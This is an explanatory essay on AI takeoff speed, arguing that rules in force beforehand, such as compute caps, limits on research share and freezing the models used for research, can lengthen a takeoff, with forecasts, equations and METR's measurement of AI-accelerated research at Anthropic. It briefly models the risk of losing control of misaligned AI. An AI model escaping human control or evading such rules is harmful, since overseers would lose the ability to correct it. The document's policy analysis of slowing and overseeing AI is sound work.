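# How governance enacted before an AI takeoff could change its speed

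## What takeoff speed is, and why it is often treated as fixed

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. The shorter this period, the faster the takeoff. A ten-year takeoff would leave time for several elections and many court cases, while a four-month takeoff might begin and end while a single bill was still in committee. People debating AI policy often assume a particular speed, treat it as a fact about the technology, and ask what governments could do in that time. The opposite view is that governments partly determine the speed through the rules they have in force when the takeoff begins.

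The underlying idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought in 2025, divides Good's loop into three, in which AI improves AI software, designs better chips, or builds and runs the chip factories. Each loop has a delay. Training a new leading model takes about three months, getting new chip technology into factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because it is wholly virtual and has the shortest delay. Better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, an effect called research feedback. If this feedback keeps progress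 accelerating through better algorithms alone, without more chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

### Where a takeoff starts and ends

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gives the classic definition of takeoff speed as how quickly AI goes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches people across cognitive work, to superintelligence. Cotra finds both terms hard to pin down and proposes measuring progress in physical technology instead. If AI took over all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, how many years of progress at the old human pace would those fields make in each calendar year? On the fast view, AI would soon create technologies in months or days that would have taken people centuries. Even on the slow view, the world would become unrecognizable within years. Cotra suspects that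 many skeptics expect no takeoff at all, only research that goes modestly faster or keeps its old pace.

Forecasters need end points they can model. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measured takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to AI that could do all of them. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead uses jobs at an AI company. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, which can replace the company's entire coding staff. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe this as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes the human researchers obsolete too. The last two are top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least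 as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence. From here on, takeoff means the period from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI.

The choice of end points changes the odds a good deal.

| Forecaster | Start | End | Under 1 year | Under 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy | AI could do 100% | about 25% | about 50% |
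| Davidson | AI could do 20% of AI research | AI could do 100% | about 10% | about 30% |
| AI Futures Project (Eli Lifland) | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 30% | 60% |

Davidson's two rows differ because he expected AI to automate its own research before it automated the wider economy. A takeoff measured from the point where AI automates 20% of the economy therefore starts when research feedback is already strong. Lifland's model produced 26% and 43%, and he raised both figures by judgment, mainly to allow for automated hardware work and for research that needs less computing power.

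All these milestones concern what AI could do. Davidson calls that capability takeoff and distinguishes it from impact takeoff, the growth of AI's effects on the world. He expected capability takeoff to take roughly three years and, if the AI is aligned (pursues the goals people intend), the spread of AI from 20% of economic tasks to nearly all of them to take about ten. Adoption is slower because new technologies typically take decades to show up in growth figures, and workers and firms that face replacement will resist. But impact could also come suddenly if a developer keeps its best models for its own research and then releases superhuman systems all at once, or if AI is misaligned. AI research, the one industry whose use of AI speeds up AI, should also face the fewest obstacles to adoption. Davidson expected regulation to apply less strongly there and developers to have more reason to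 use their newest models, so impact should follow capability closely.

### A later start and a longer takeoff

Timelines forecast when a given level of AI will arrive, which is a separate question from takeoff speed. Some models cover only timelines. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), for example, predicts when AI will automate research but not how fast AI will progress afterward.

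A rule can act on either quantity. Suppose that, with no new rules, an Automated Coder would arrive in January 2028 and top-expert-dominating AI in January 2029. A one-year halt to all frontier development during 2027 might move those dates to January 2029 and January 2030. The takeoff comes later and still lasts twelve months. Now suppose instead that a law limits the computing power developers may give to automated research, and that the limit binds only once an Automated Coder exists. The start might stay at January 2028 while the end moves to January 2030, which doubles the length. (The first example assumes that nothing piles up during the halt. If chips and untried ideas accumulate, an overhang, the takeoff that follows could be shorter than twelve months.)

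In practice, a change in the pace of AI progress tends to shift both the start date of a takeoff and its speed. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, had AI go from full coding automation to superintelligence over the course of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, starting later and lasting about 50% longer. Forecasts also tend to link an earlier start with a faster takeoff. When Davidson assumed that AGI needs far less training than his median guess, which would bring it sooner, his probability of a takeoff lasting under a year rose from about 25% to about 40%.

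The distinction matters for governments because a later start gives a legislature more years to act on forecasts, while a longer takeoff gives it more time to act on what it observes during the takeoff.

### Why reaction might come too late

Regulation, liability and public pressure are reactive levers, meaning that they mostly work after somebody gets hurt or a danger becomes plain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, presents at length the standard argument that these levers fail in a fast takeoff. It uses a thought experiment in which the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 are packed into ten years. On that timeline, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first bomb test, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

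When technology speeds up, people still think and negotiate at the same pace, and many institutions still run on rigid schedules. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. Instead, for people and institutions, a tenfold acceleration of technology is like staying awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help, but according to the paper, human brains and institutional calendars would still limit the pace. Societies usually learn to regulate a technology by trial and error, which would be too slow.

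Reactive levers can help only if the delay between a visible danger and an effective response is shorter than the time left before the takeoff ends. A moderate change in the takeoff's length can therefore make a useless lever useful. Suppose the delay is two years and the warning comes on the first day. The response would arrive six months after the end of an eighteen-month takeoff, but would have a year to work in a three-year one.

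This argument treats takeoff speed as exogenous, meaning fixed from outside the analysis. It holds that the delay is too long compared with the forecast length of the takeoff, but leaves out the possibility that different rules would change that length. The introduction to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists six things to do now, including keeping data centers spread across democratic countries and building AI tools for collective decisions. All six would help people cope with a fast takeoff without slowing it.

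The forecasters themselves attach conditions to their estimates. Davidson put the step from AGI to superintelligence at under a year "absent humanity choosing to go slower", and added that humanity should. Forethought gives about even odds that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, "absent human bottlenecks like regulation", and notes that counting such bottlenecks would lower the odds. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Because these forecasts assume that policy does little to slow progress, they can't be used to prove that it would have no effect.

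### Speed as partly a result of rules

The rival claim is that takeoff speed is endogenous, meaning that it depends partly on the choices under analysis. On this view, the length of a takeoff depends on the inputs to AI research, and some of those inputs depend on rules already in force when the takeoff begins.

People who build these models agree on the first half. Their models' inputs include labor, both human and artificial, and compute, meaning the chips, data centers and power used to train, run and experiment on AI models. In the AI Futures Project's model, a company that has automated its coding runs short of compute for experiments, and further gains in coding then matter less and less. Davidson found that the takeoffs of under a year in his framework rely heavily on developers quickly shifting a larger fraction of the world's chips to training, which laws can regulate.

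People disagree mainly about the second half. On the endogenous view, governments that enact a limit in advance don't have to keep up with events, because the limit is already binding when takeoff starts. This doesn't mean that a government can choose the speed of takeoff, or that rules always slow it down, since a badly designed rule might shorten the takeoff.

A defender of the exogenous view could reasonably reply that speed may depend on rules in principle but hardly respond to any rule a government would actually pass. In the AI Futures Project's model, the fastest takeoffs usually come from improvements in research taste (the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments), and these improvements can keep progress accelerating without more compute. Developers might also move their work abroad or hide it. If such arguments hold, treating speed as fixed is a harmless simplification. But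 they are about particular inputs and rules, so one has to check them for each rule.

The speed people expect also affects the rules they want. Cotra thinks much of the disagreement over whether to slow AI down comes from different beliefs about takeoff. Someone who expects a century of technology to arrive all at once will give up a lot for an extra year or two to absorb it, while someone who expects slightly faster growth sees only the drawbacks of delay. But fear of a fast takeoff can also make a government hurry, if it believes that a six-month lead in AI would become a lead of centuries in weapons.

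Such expectations have affected Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In June 2026 the company suggested that a slowdown might benefit the world if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. Pausing general release affects impact takeoff, but by itself it leaves a developer free to keep using the models for research.

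This two-way influence makes the historical evidence harder to interpret. If governments adopt the strictest rules when they expect the fastest progress, strict rules and fast progress will occur together even where the rules do slow progress.

### Evidence that research feedback has begun

The best public measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but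 would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

A faster pace alone would not show feedback, since a company can also speed up by hiring or buying chips. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Steady growth in compute may still drive much of the underlying progress. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, AI's contribution to the pace is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

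The measurement has weaknesses. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's benchmarks are close to saturated, and progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check on how it splits compute between capability and safety work, so METR could not verify Anthropic's research share, the fraction of compute that goes into making models more capable. Several proposed rules would need that number.

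Five days later Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its filing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the test has three conditions: one year must bring as much progress as two years would at the baseline pace, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and progress must seem likely to accelerate further if the trend continues. Anthropic may "observe or expect" the doubling. It relied on expectation, citing future models and its overall rate of progress, but did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

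The determination is therefore weaker evidence than METR's estimate of what has already happened, though it supports the same conclusion. Neither document describes a finished takeoff. Feedback has started, but people still do much of the most important research. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic says in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model does not seem close to replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

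The two organizations had more trouble agreeing on when the threshold was crossed. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved leaned against that view. As Zinner points out, benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them. Anthropic, which had access to all of its own data, acknowledged in a November 2 filing that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only after it occurred.

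## How rules enter the equation for takeoff speed

The effect of a rule on takeoff speed depends on which input to AI research the rule changes, and on how strongly progress responds to that input. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts both into one equation for a single leading AI developer:

pace = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures capability with an index, F, which runs from 0 (the Automated Coder) to 1 (top-expert-dominating AI). The pace of takeoff is how fast F rises. Rules can act on some of the equation's other terms, each in a different way, but not on the rest.

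| Term | Meaning | Rules that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| φ(F) | How productive research is with the help of AI of capability F | Limits on which models may do AI research |
| x | The developer's research share | Compute floors, caps on the share, pauses (which set x to zero) |
| K | The developer's total compute | Compute caps, limits on chips, data centers or power |
| ε | How strongly the pace responds to research compute | None, since it is a property of the research |

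φ(F) represents research feedback, so it rises with F. The product xK is the compute that goes into research, and the exponent ε sets how strongly that compute affects speed. If ε is 1/2, the pace is proportional to the square root of research compute, so four times the compute doubles the pace and a fifth of the compute cuts it to about 45%. Researchers disagree about how far compute limits research. Rules that restrict only public release don't appear in the equation.

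### The calibration

Gan takes the length of a full-speed takeoff, 18 months, from AI Futures Project's proposals for US regulation, *How to pace the US frontier*. *How to pace the US frontier* gives that number as an example and describes takeoff speed as highly uncertain. Gan then assumes that compute doubles every six months, which is roughly how fast the compute in training runs has grown since the early 2010s. Half of the compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. The exponent ε is 1/2, and research becomes ten times as productive over the takeoff.

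These inputs are judgments, because nobody has observed a takeoff. Gan also chose the constant that sets the overall speed so that the answer would come out at 18 months. The equation can therefore show how much longer a rule would make a takeoff, given a length without the rule, but it can't predict how long a takeoff will last.

With these numbers, compute grows eightfold over the takeoff, which multiplies the pace of research by 2.8. Feedback multiplies it by another ten, so research at the end runs about 28 times as fast as at the start. At the halfway point of the index, F = 1/2, AI has made research about 3.2 times as productive as it was with the Automated Coder.

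### Solving for the dates

In the calibration, φ(F) = θ · 10^F, where θ is the constant that sets the overall speed. Moving everything that depends on capability to one side gives

dF / (θ · 10^F) = √(xK) dt

On the left is the research work needed for each small gain in capability, which shrinks as AI gets better at research. On the right is the research capacity available in each moment. Because compute doubles every six months, its square root doubles every twelve. Adding up both sides from the start of the takeoff, with t in months and K₀ for the initial compute, gives

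(1 − 10^(−F)) / (θ ln 10) = √(xK₀) · (12 / ln 2) · (2^(t/12) − 1)

Choosing θ so that F reaches 1 at month 18 when x is 0.5 removes the remaining constants:

t = 12 · log₂[1 + 2.03 · √(0.5/x) · (1 − 10^(−F))]

At full speed, the formula puts the halfway point at month 15.1, so the developer covers the first half of the capability range in about fifteen months and the second half in about three. A lower research share enters the formula directly. Slower compute growth changes the right-hand side of the preceding equation, and freezing the models used for research changes the left-hand side, because 10^F stays at 1.

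The table applies one change at a time, from the first day of the takeoff. All figures are in months.

| Change | Whole takeoff | Second half of the capability range | Added in total | Added in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full speed) | 18.0 | 2.9 | – | – |
| Research share cut from 50% to 10% | 28.2 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Compute growth halved (doubling every 12 months) | 22.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
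| Compute frozen at its initial level | 31.7 | 7.6 | 13.7 | 4.7 |
| Research models frozen at Automated Coder level | 30.1 | 9.2 | 12.1 | 6.3 |

In the last row, the developer keeps building better models but may use only AI at the level of the Automated Coder for its research. Gan models a milder version, in which researchers may use any model past a certain age, so the permitted level rises over time.

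### Where the added months fall

Cutting the research share adds ten months to the takeoff, more than nine of them in the first half of the capability range. The second half adds little delay because the limit is a fixed percentage of the developer's compute, which keeps growing. At the start, research runs at 45% of the full-speed pace. The slowed developer reaches the halfway point nine months late, with about three times as much compute as it would have had there at full speed. Its research then runs at 77% of the full-speed pace for that level of capability, rising to 80% by the end.

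This rule could delay any level of capability by at most 14 months, because compute grows fivefold in that time and offsets the fivefold cut in the research share. Gan also points out that a developer whose research share is capped could buy more chips to restore its speed.

By contrast, freezing the research models slows research more as the takeoff proceeds. At first the freeze has no effect, because the Automated Coder is the best model available. Compared with using the newest model, it cuts research productivity by a factor of 3.2 at the halfway point and by a factor of ten at the end. The freeze therefore multiplies the work needed for the first half by 1.7 and for the second half by 5.3. About half of the added time comes in the second half.

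AI Futures Project reached the same conclusion with its own, more detailed model. Limiting capability research to a constant percentage of compute delays progress mostly at low levels of capability, while restricting the models used for research slows progress more at high levels. The group considers late months much more valuable because moving too fast is more dangerous by then and the AI available to help with alignment and governance is better. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the range, which a full-speed developer crosses in under three months.

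When the added months come also matters for regulators who act only once a danger is visible. If the danger becomes visible at the halfway point, a law that cut the research share to 10% would leave them 3.7 months to respond, about three weeks more than without the law. Freezing the research models would leave them nine months. But if a legislature starts work when the Automated Coder arrives, an early month helps it as much as a late one. Early months may also have an advantage if security is poor, because the models that rivals can steal or copy during that time are weaker.

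Delay late in a takeoff can also do harm. Gan distinguishes the danger of running a powerful model, which accumulates every month, from the danger of each step to a stronger one, which doesn't depend on speed. If safety research achieved nothing, a slower takeoff would only add months of exposure. In that case, compute floors that delay progress by a year raise the probability of losing control of AI by 5.4 percentage points from a baseline of 75%. A lag on research models that causes the same one-year delay raises it by 16.8 points, because the delay comes when the models are most dangerous.

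If safety research is as productive as Gan's scenario assumes, both rules reduce the risk, the floors by 59 points and the lag by 7. The floors have a larger effect mainly because they also raise safety research from 5% to 25% of compute. A month of delay helps only if someone uses it to make the models safer or bring them under control.

### The speed without rules changes the ranking

The 18-month baseline affects which rule looks strongest. Gan reports that the AI Futures Model's published forecasts for this stretch have medians between 9 and 18 months, with a substantial chance of several years. The next table shows how many months each rule adds at different full-speed lengths, with the other assumptions unchanged.

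| Change | 9-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research share cut to 10% | 7.0 | 10.2 | 12.7 |
| Compute growth halved | 1.2 | 4.5 | 16.1 |
| Compute frozen | 2.8 | 13.7 | 85.2 |
| Research models frozen | 8.5 | 12.1 | 14.9 |

Freezing compute adds seven years to a three-year takeoff, during which compute would otherwise have grown 64-fold. It adds less than three months to a nine-month takeoff, because compute would have grown little in that time. Limits on compute growth therefore have the least effect on the fast takeoffs that people worry about most. The other two rules act on what the developer already has, and their effects vary much less.

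If takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, the three compute rules lengthen it to 28, 22.5 and 32 months whatever the shape of φ(F), although the shape affects how that time is split between the two halves. The totals depend on ε, however. With the full-speed length still at 18 months, the share cut gives a takeoff of 24 months if ε is 1/4 and 31 months if ε is 1.

The effect of freezing the research models depends on how strong the feedback is. If AI made research only three times as productive over the takeoff, instead of ten, the freeze would lengthen the takeoff to 24 months. If AI made research thirty times as productive, the freeze would lengthen it to 35 months. People who doubt that the feedback is strong should therefore expect this rule to have small drawbacks as well as small benefits.

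### The returns parameter r

Gan assumes that feedback makes research ten times as productive. Other researchers model whether feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more compute.

Davidson's 2023 framework, an early attempt, split AI research into many tasks and estimated how much additional effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software) would take AI from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. In this framework, a limit on compute affects both research and training. With Davidson's original settings, the framework predicted AGI in 2040. AI Futures Project reports that newer data on compute and algorithms move this to the late 2020s or early 2030s. This shift of about a decade, with no change to the equations, is a good reason to distrust the absolute dates from any of these models.

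Later work reduced the question to one number, the returns parameter r, which is how many times AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. Software counts as doubled when the same compute can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when the AI has improved in some equally useful way.

The threshold for a software intelligence explosion is r = 1. Once AI does the research, doubling the software also doubles the research workforce, but the next doubling is harder to achieve. If r is above 1, the larger workforce more than makes up for the added difficulty, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, which produces the explosion. If r is exactly 1, doublings come at a steady rate, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the last.

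Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives r a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that it is above 1 when AI takes over the research. In its model, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the previous one, where p is how strongly the pace responds to more researchers working in parallel. With the median p of 0.3, an r of 1.2 makes each doubling about 3% shorter than the last, while an r of 3.6 makes it 14% shorter and 0.4 makes it 37% longer. In the model, r also falls toward zero as software approaches its physical limits, so even an explosion eventually slows down.

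The evidence for the estimate of 1.2 is limited. The best data, on the efficiency of training image-recognition systems, gave an estimate of 1.4. Forethought raised this to 4 because better software also makes AI more capable and because developers keep improving models after the main training run. It then lowered the figure to 1.2, mainly because compute would stop growing and good ideas run out. Each adjustment is reasonable, but several are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold.

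Forethought's simulations hold compute constant once AI has fully automated AI research, so they also describe what would happen if a government froze compute at that point. They give about a 60% chance that AI would still make more than three years' worth of progress at recent rates within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. But they leave out pauses for safety work or legal review, which many rules would require.

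If r is above 1, rules that rely on a fixed compute threshold also go out of date. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that rapid software progress would let developers build far more capable systems below any given threshold. They conclude that governments would have to monitor research progress and test the models that companies use internally.

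### Efficiency and capability

Using a single r assumes that better AI is equivalent to more AI, so that enough copies of a weak model could do the work of a brilliant researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops this assumption and calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform.

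Progress accelerates without more compute only if both returns are above 1. If only efficiency improves quickly, AI finishes its own tasks faster but still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves quickly, AI takes over more tasks but has to do them all with the same compute.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff, which gives 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability returns, he combines METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete with data on how long research tasks take people, which gives 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion. The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves, with estimates in his sources ranging from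 about 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

Tadepalli suggests that governments that want to slow AI should target efficiency. In his model, lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out a software intelligence explosion at his central estimate, while a small reduction in capability returns would change nothing in the long run. But at the top of his interval, the required reduction is 60%, and a regulator couldn't tell which case applied. It is also unclear how a law would hold back research that makes models cheaper to run. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and AI with better research taste than any person.

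In the AI Futures Project's model, the fastest takeoffs usually require research taste to improve faster than useful experiments become harder to find. In some of its simulations, the acceleration fades, and AI reaches superintelligence only after the developer gets more compute. In those cases, a compute cap would determine whether the takeoff finishes, a much larger effect than any in Gan's model.

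### What survives a change of model

The estimated delays and the ranking of the rules differ from model to model, but the direction of the effects is more robust. Less research compute slows progress in all of these models, provided that developers comply and can't make up the difference elsewhere.

In both Forethought's model and Tadepalli's, a one-time cut in compute slows the process but doesn't change whether the feedback can sustain itself, because that depends on the returns to research and not on the amount of compute. Freezing the AI used for research breaks the feedback loop in both models, since better AI no longer adds to the research effort. A freeze therefore has a larger effect when the feedback is stronger, and more of the delay comes late in the takeoff.

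## Caps on compute

A law could cap the compute in a single training run, the size of a single cluster of chips, or the total stock of chips or data centers. These caps would have different effects because developers use compute for much more than training. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) say that developers also use it to run experiments, generate training data, serve customers, and run models in-house to automate and monitor research. They assume that training publicly released models takes 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

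| Cap on | Large training runs | Experiments | Running AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single run | Stops them growing | Affects only experiments above the cap | No direct effect |
| A cluster | Makes them take longer, unless developers can train across several sites | Affects only tests that need many chips at once | Little effect, since copies can run at separate sites |
| Total chips or data centers | Slows them | Slows them | Slows it |

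### What each cap leaves running

Existing laws impose duties on large training runs but don't ban them. The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for models that took more than 10^25 operations to train. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration later dropped, set its threshold at 10^26. A ban above a fixed threshold would affect more developers every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning find that a threshold at one-tenth of the largest training run to date would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. A threshold of this kind works for reporting duties but not for a cap, because it rises with the largest run.

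A fixed cap on the size of a run would slow progress but not stop it, because algorithms would keep improving. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, developers spend 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Together these multiply effective compute by about ten a year. Under a cap, the first two could no longer enlarge the biggest runs, so the effective size of the largest run would grow threefold a year instead of tenfold. If capability rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute, progress would continue at a little under half its usual pace.

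During a takeoff the cap would matter less. If AIs doing research raised algorithmic gains from threefold to thirtyfold a year, the same cap would remove only a little over a quarter of the progress. The cap would also free compute for experiments and for those AIs, which could speed up algorithmic progress. Gan's equation can't represent a run cap, because such a cap changes neither a developer's total compute nor its research share.

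A cap on cluster size mainly makes training take longer. A run of 10^26 operations takes about three months on 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working at 40% of their theoretical speed, and six months on 16,000. Developers could avoid the delay by training one model across several sites, and methods for doing this are improving. AI systems that do research are even easier to spread out, since thousands of copies can work on separate problems in separate buildings.

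A cap on total compute affects every use, but how much it slows growth depends on the unit it is set in. Kumar and Manning cite a forecast in which the world's AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year, with a factor of 1.35 from additional chips and 1.65 from better ones. Freezing the number of chips would therefore allow more than half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale), as long as developers could replace old chips with new ones. Limits on power or floor space would similarly leave room for growth from better chips. Developers also decide which uses to cut. In Gan's scenario, 45% of compute serves customers, so a developer that lost 45% of its chips could keep its research at full speed by giving up the revenue from those customers.

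### Whether AI labor can replace experiments

Under a cap on total compute, better algorithms would still let the same chips run more AI researchers, but not necessarily more of the experiments those researchers need. The larger workforce might compensate by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones, or it might produce ideas faster than they can be tested at large scale.

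Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here it is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labor rises when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. Above 1, the two are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input holds back the whole. At zero, extra labor is worthless without extra compute. The standard formula for research effort is

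F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is compute for experiments, L is labor and γ sets the weight of compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). The table starts from one unit of each input, with γ at 1/2, and then gives the developer a hundred times as much labor.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labor | After halving compute for experiments | After halving both inputs |
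|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30.3 | 28.7 | 15.1 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 1/2 (complements) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If labor and experiments are substitutes, halving the compute for experiments reduces research effort by only 5%. If they are complements, it reduces effort by half, and no amount of labor can raise effort above twice its starting level. The last column applies to a cap on total compute, because AIs that do research also run on chips. Halving a developer's chips halves its research effort whatever σ is, unless the developer shifts compute to research from other uses. The value of σ determines whether better algorithms can later make up the loss.

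Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the conditions for a software intelligence explosion depend heavily on σ. If σ is above 1, the returns parameter r must exceed 1, as in the simpler models. If σ is below 1, each proportional improvement in algorithms must make the next one easier to find. They consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI. Gan's equation multiplies feedback by compute, much as in the σ = 1 case, so its estimate of 32 months for a takeoff with frozen compute falls between these two cases.

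They estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year. Headcounts came from the data firm PitchBook, training compute and chip rental prices from Epoch AI, and wages from financial statements, job postings and salary websites. They had no data series for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training compute in every year, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

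The first version of the model treats compute as an ordinary input. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that labor and compute are strong substitutes.

The second version measures experiments relative to the size of the leading models, since a technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The input is now the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. Each of these experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages, because training runs grew faster than computing became cheaper. Their share of spending still rose, as it would if companies couldn't do without them. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error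 of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two versions differ on what companies were buying when they bought compute, and the data can't show which is right. The second estimate is more fragile. Whitfill and Wu fixed research compute at a third of training compute, which in effect assumes that the number of experiments near the frontier never changed. Once the regression also controls for training compute, prices can explain only headcount. The first version has better data, but adding training compute to the regression completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the first version were correct.

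Neither estimate covers conditions like a takeoff, because the data come from years when people did the research and the ratio of labor to compute was far lower than it would be with millions of AI researchers. The second estimate also assumes that researchers' ability to extrapolate from small experiments to large models stays constant. If AI became steadily better at this, each unit of compute would yield more useful experiments, and compute would be less of a bottleneck. This is one way better research taste could keep a takeoff going under a cap.

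Under the second version, where compute matters most, a cap on single runs without a cap on total compute could speed up algorithmic research. If the largest run stops growing while a developer's other compute keeps growing, the developer can run more experiments near the frontier each year.

### What researchers could discover under a cap

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) looks more directly at how much compute past discoveries used. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the main phase of training, that went into the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each, he added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language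 models, used about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine innovations used a negligible number of operations. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which needed a brief test on many chips but no full training run.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fit under different caps. Limiting total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, and limiting hardware to eight H100s would have ruled out a similar share. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

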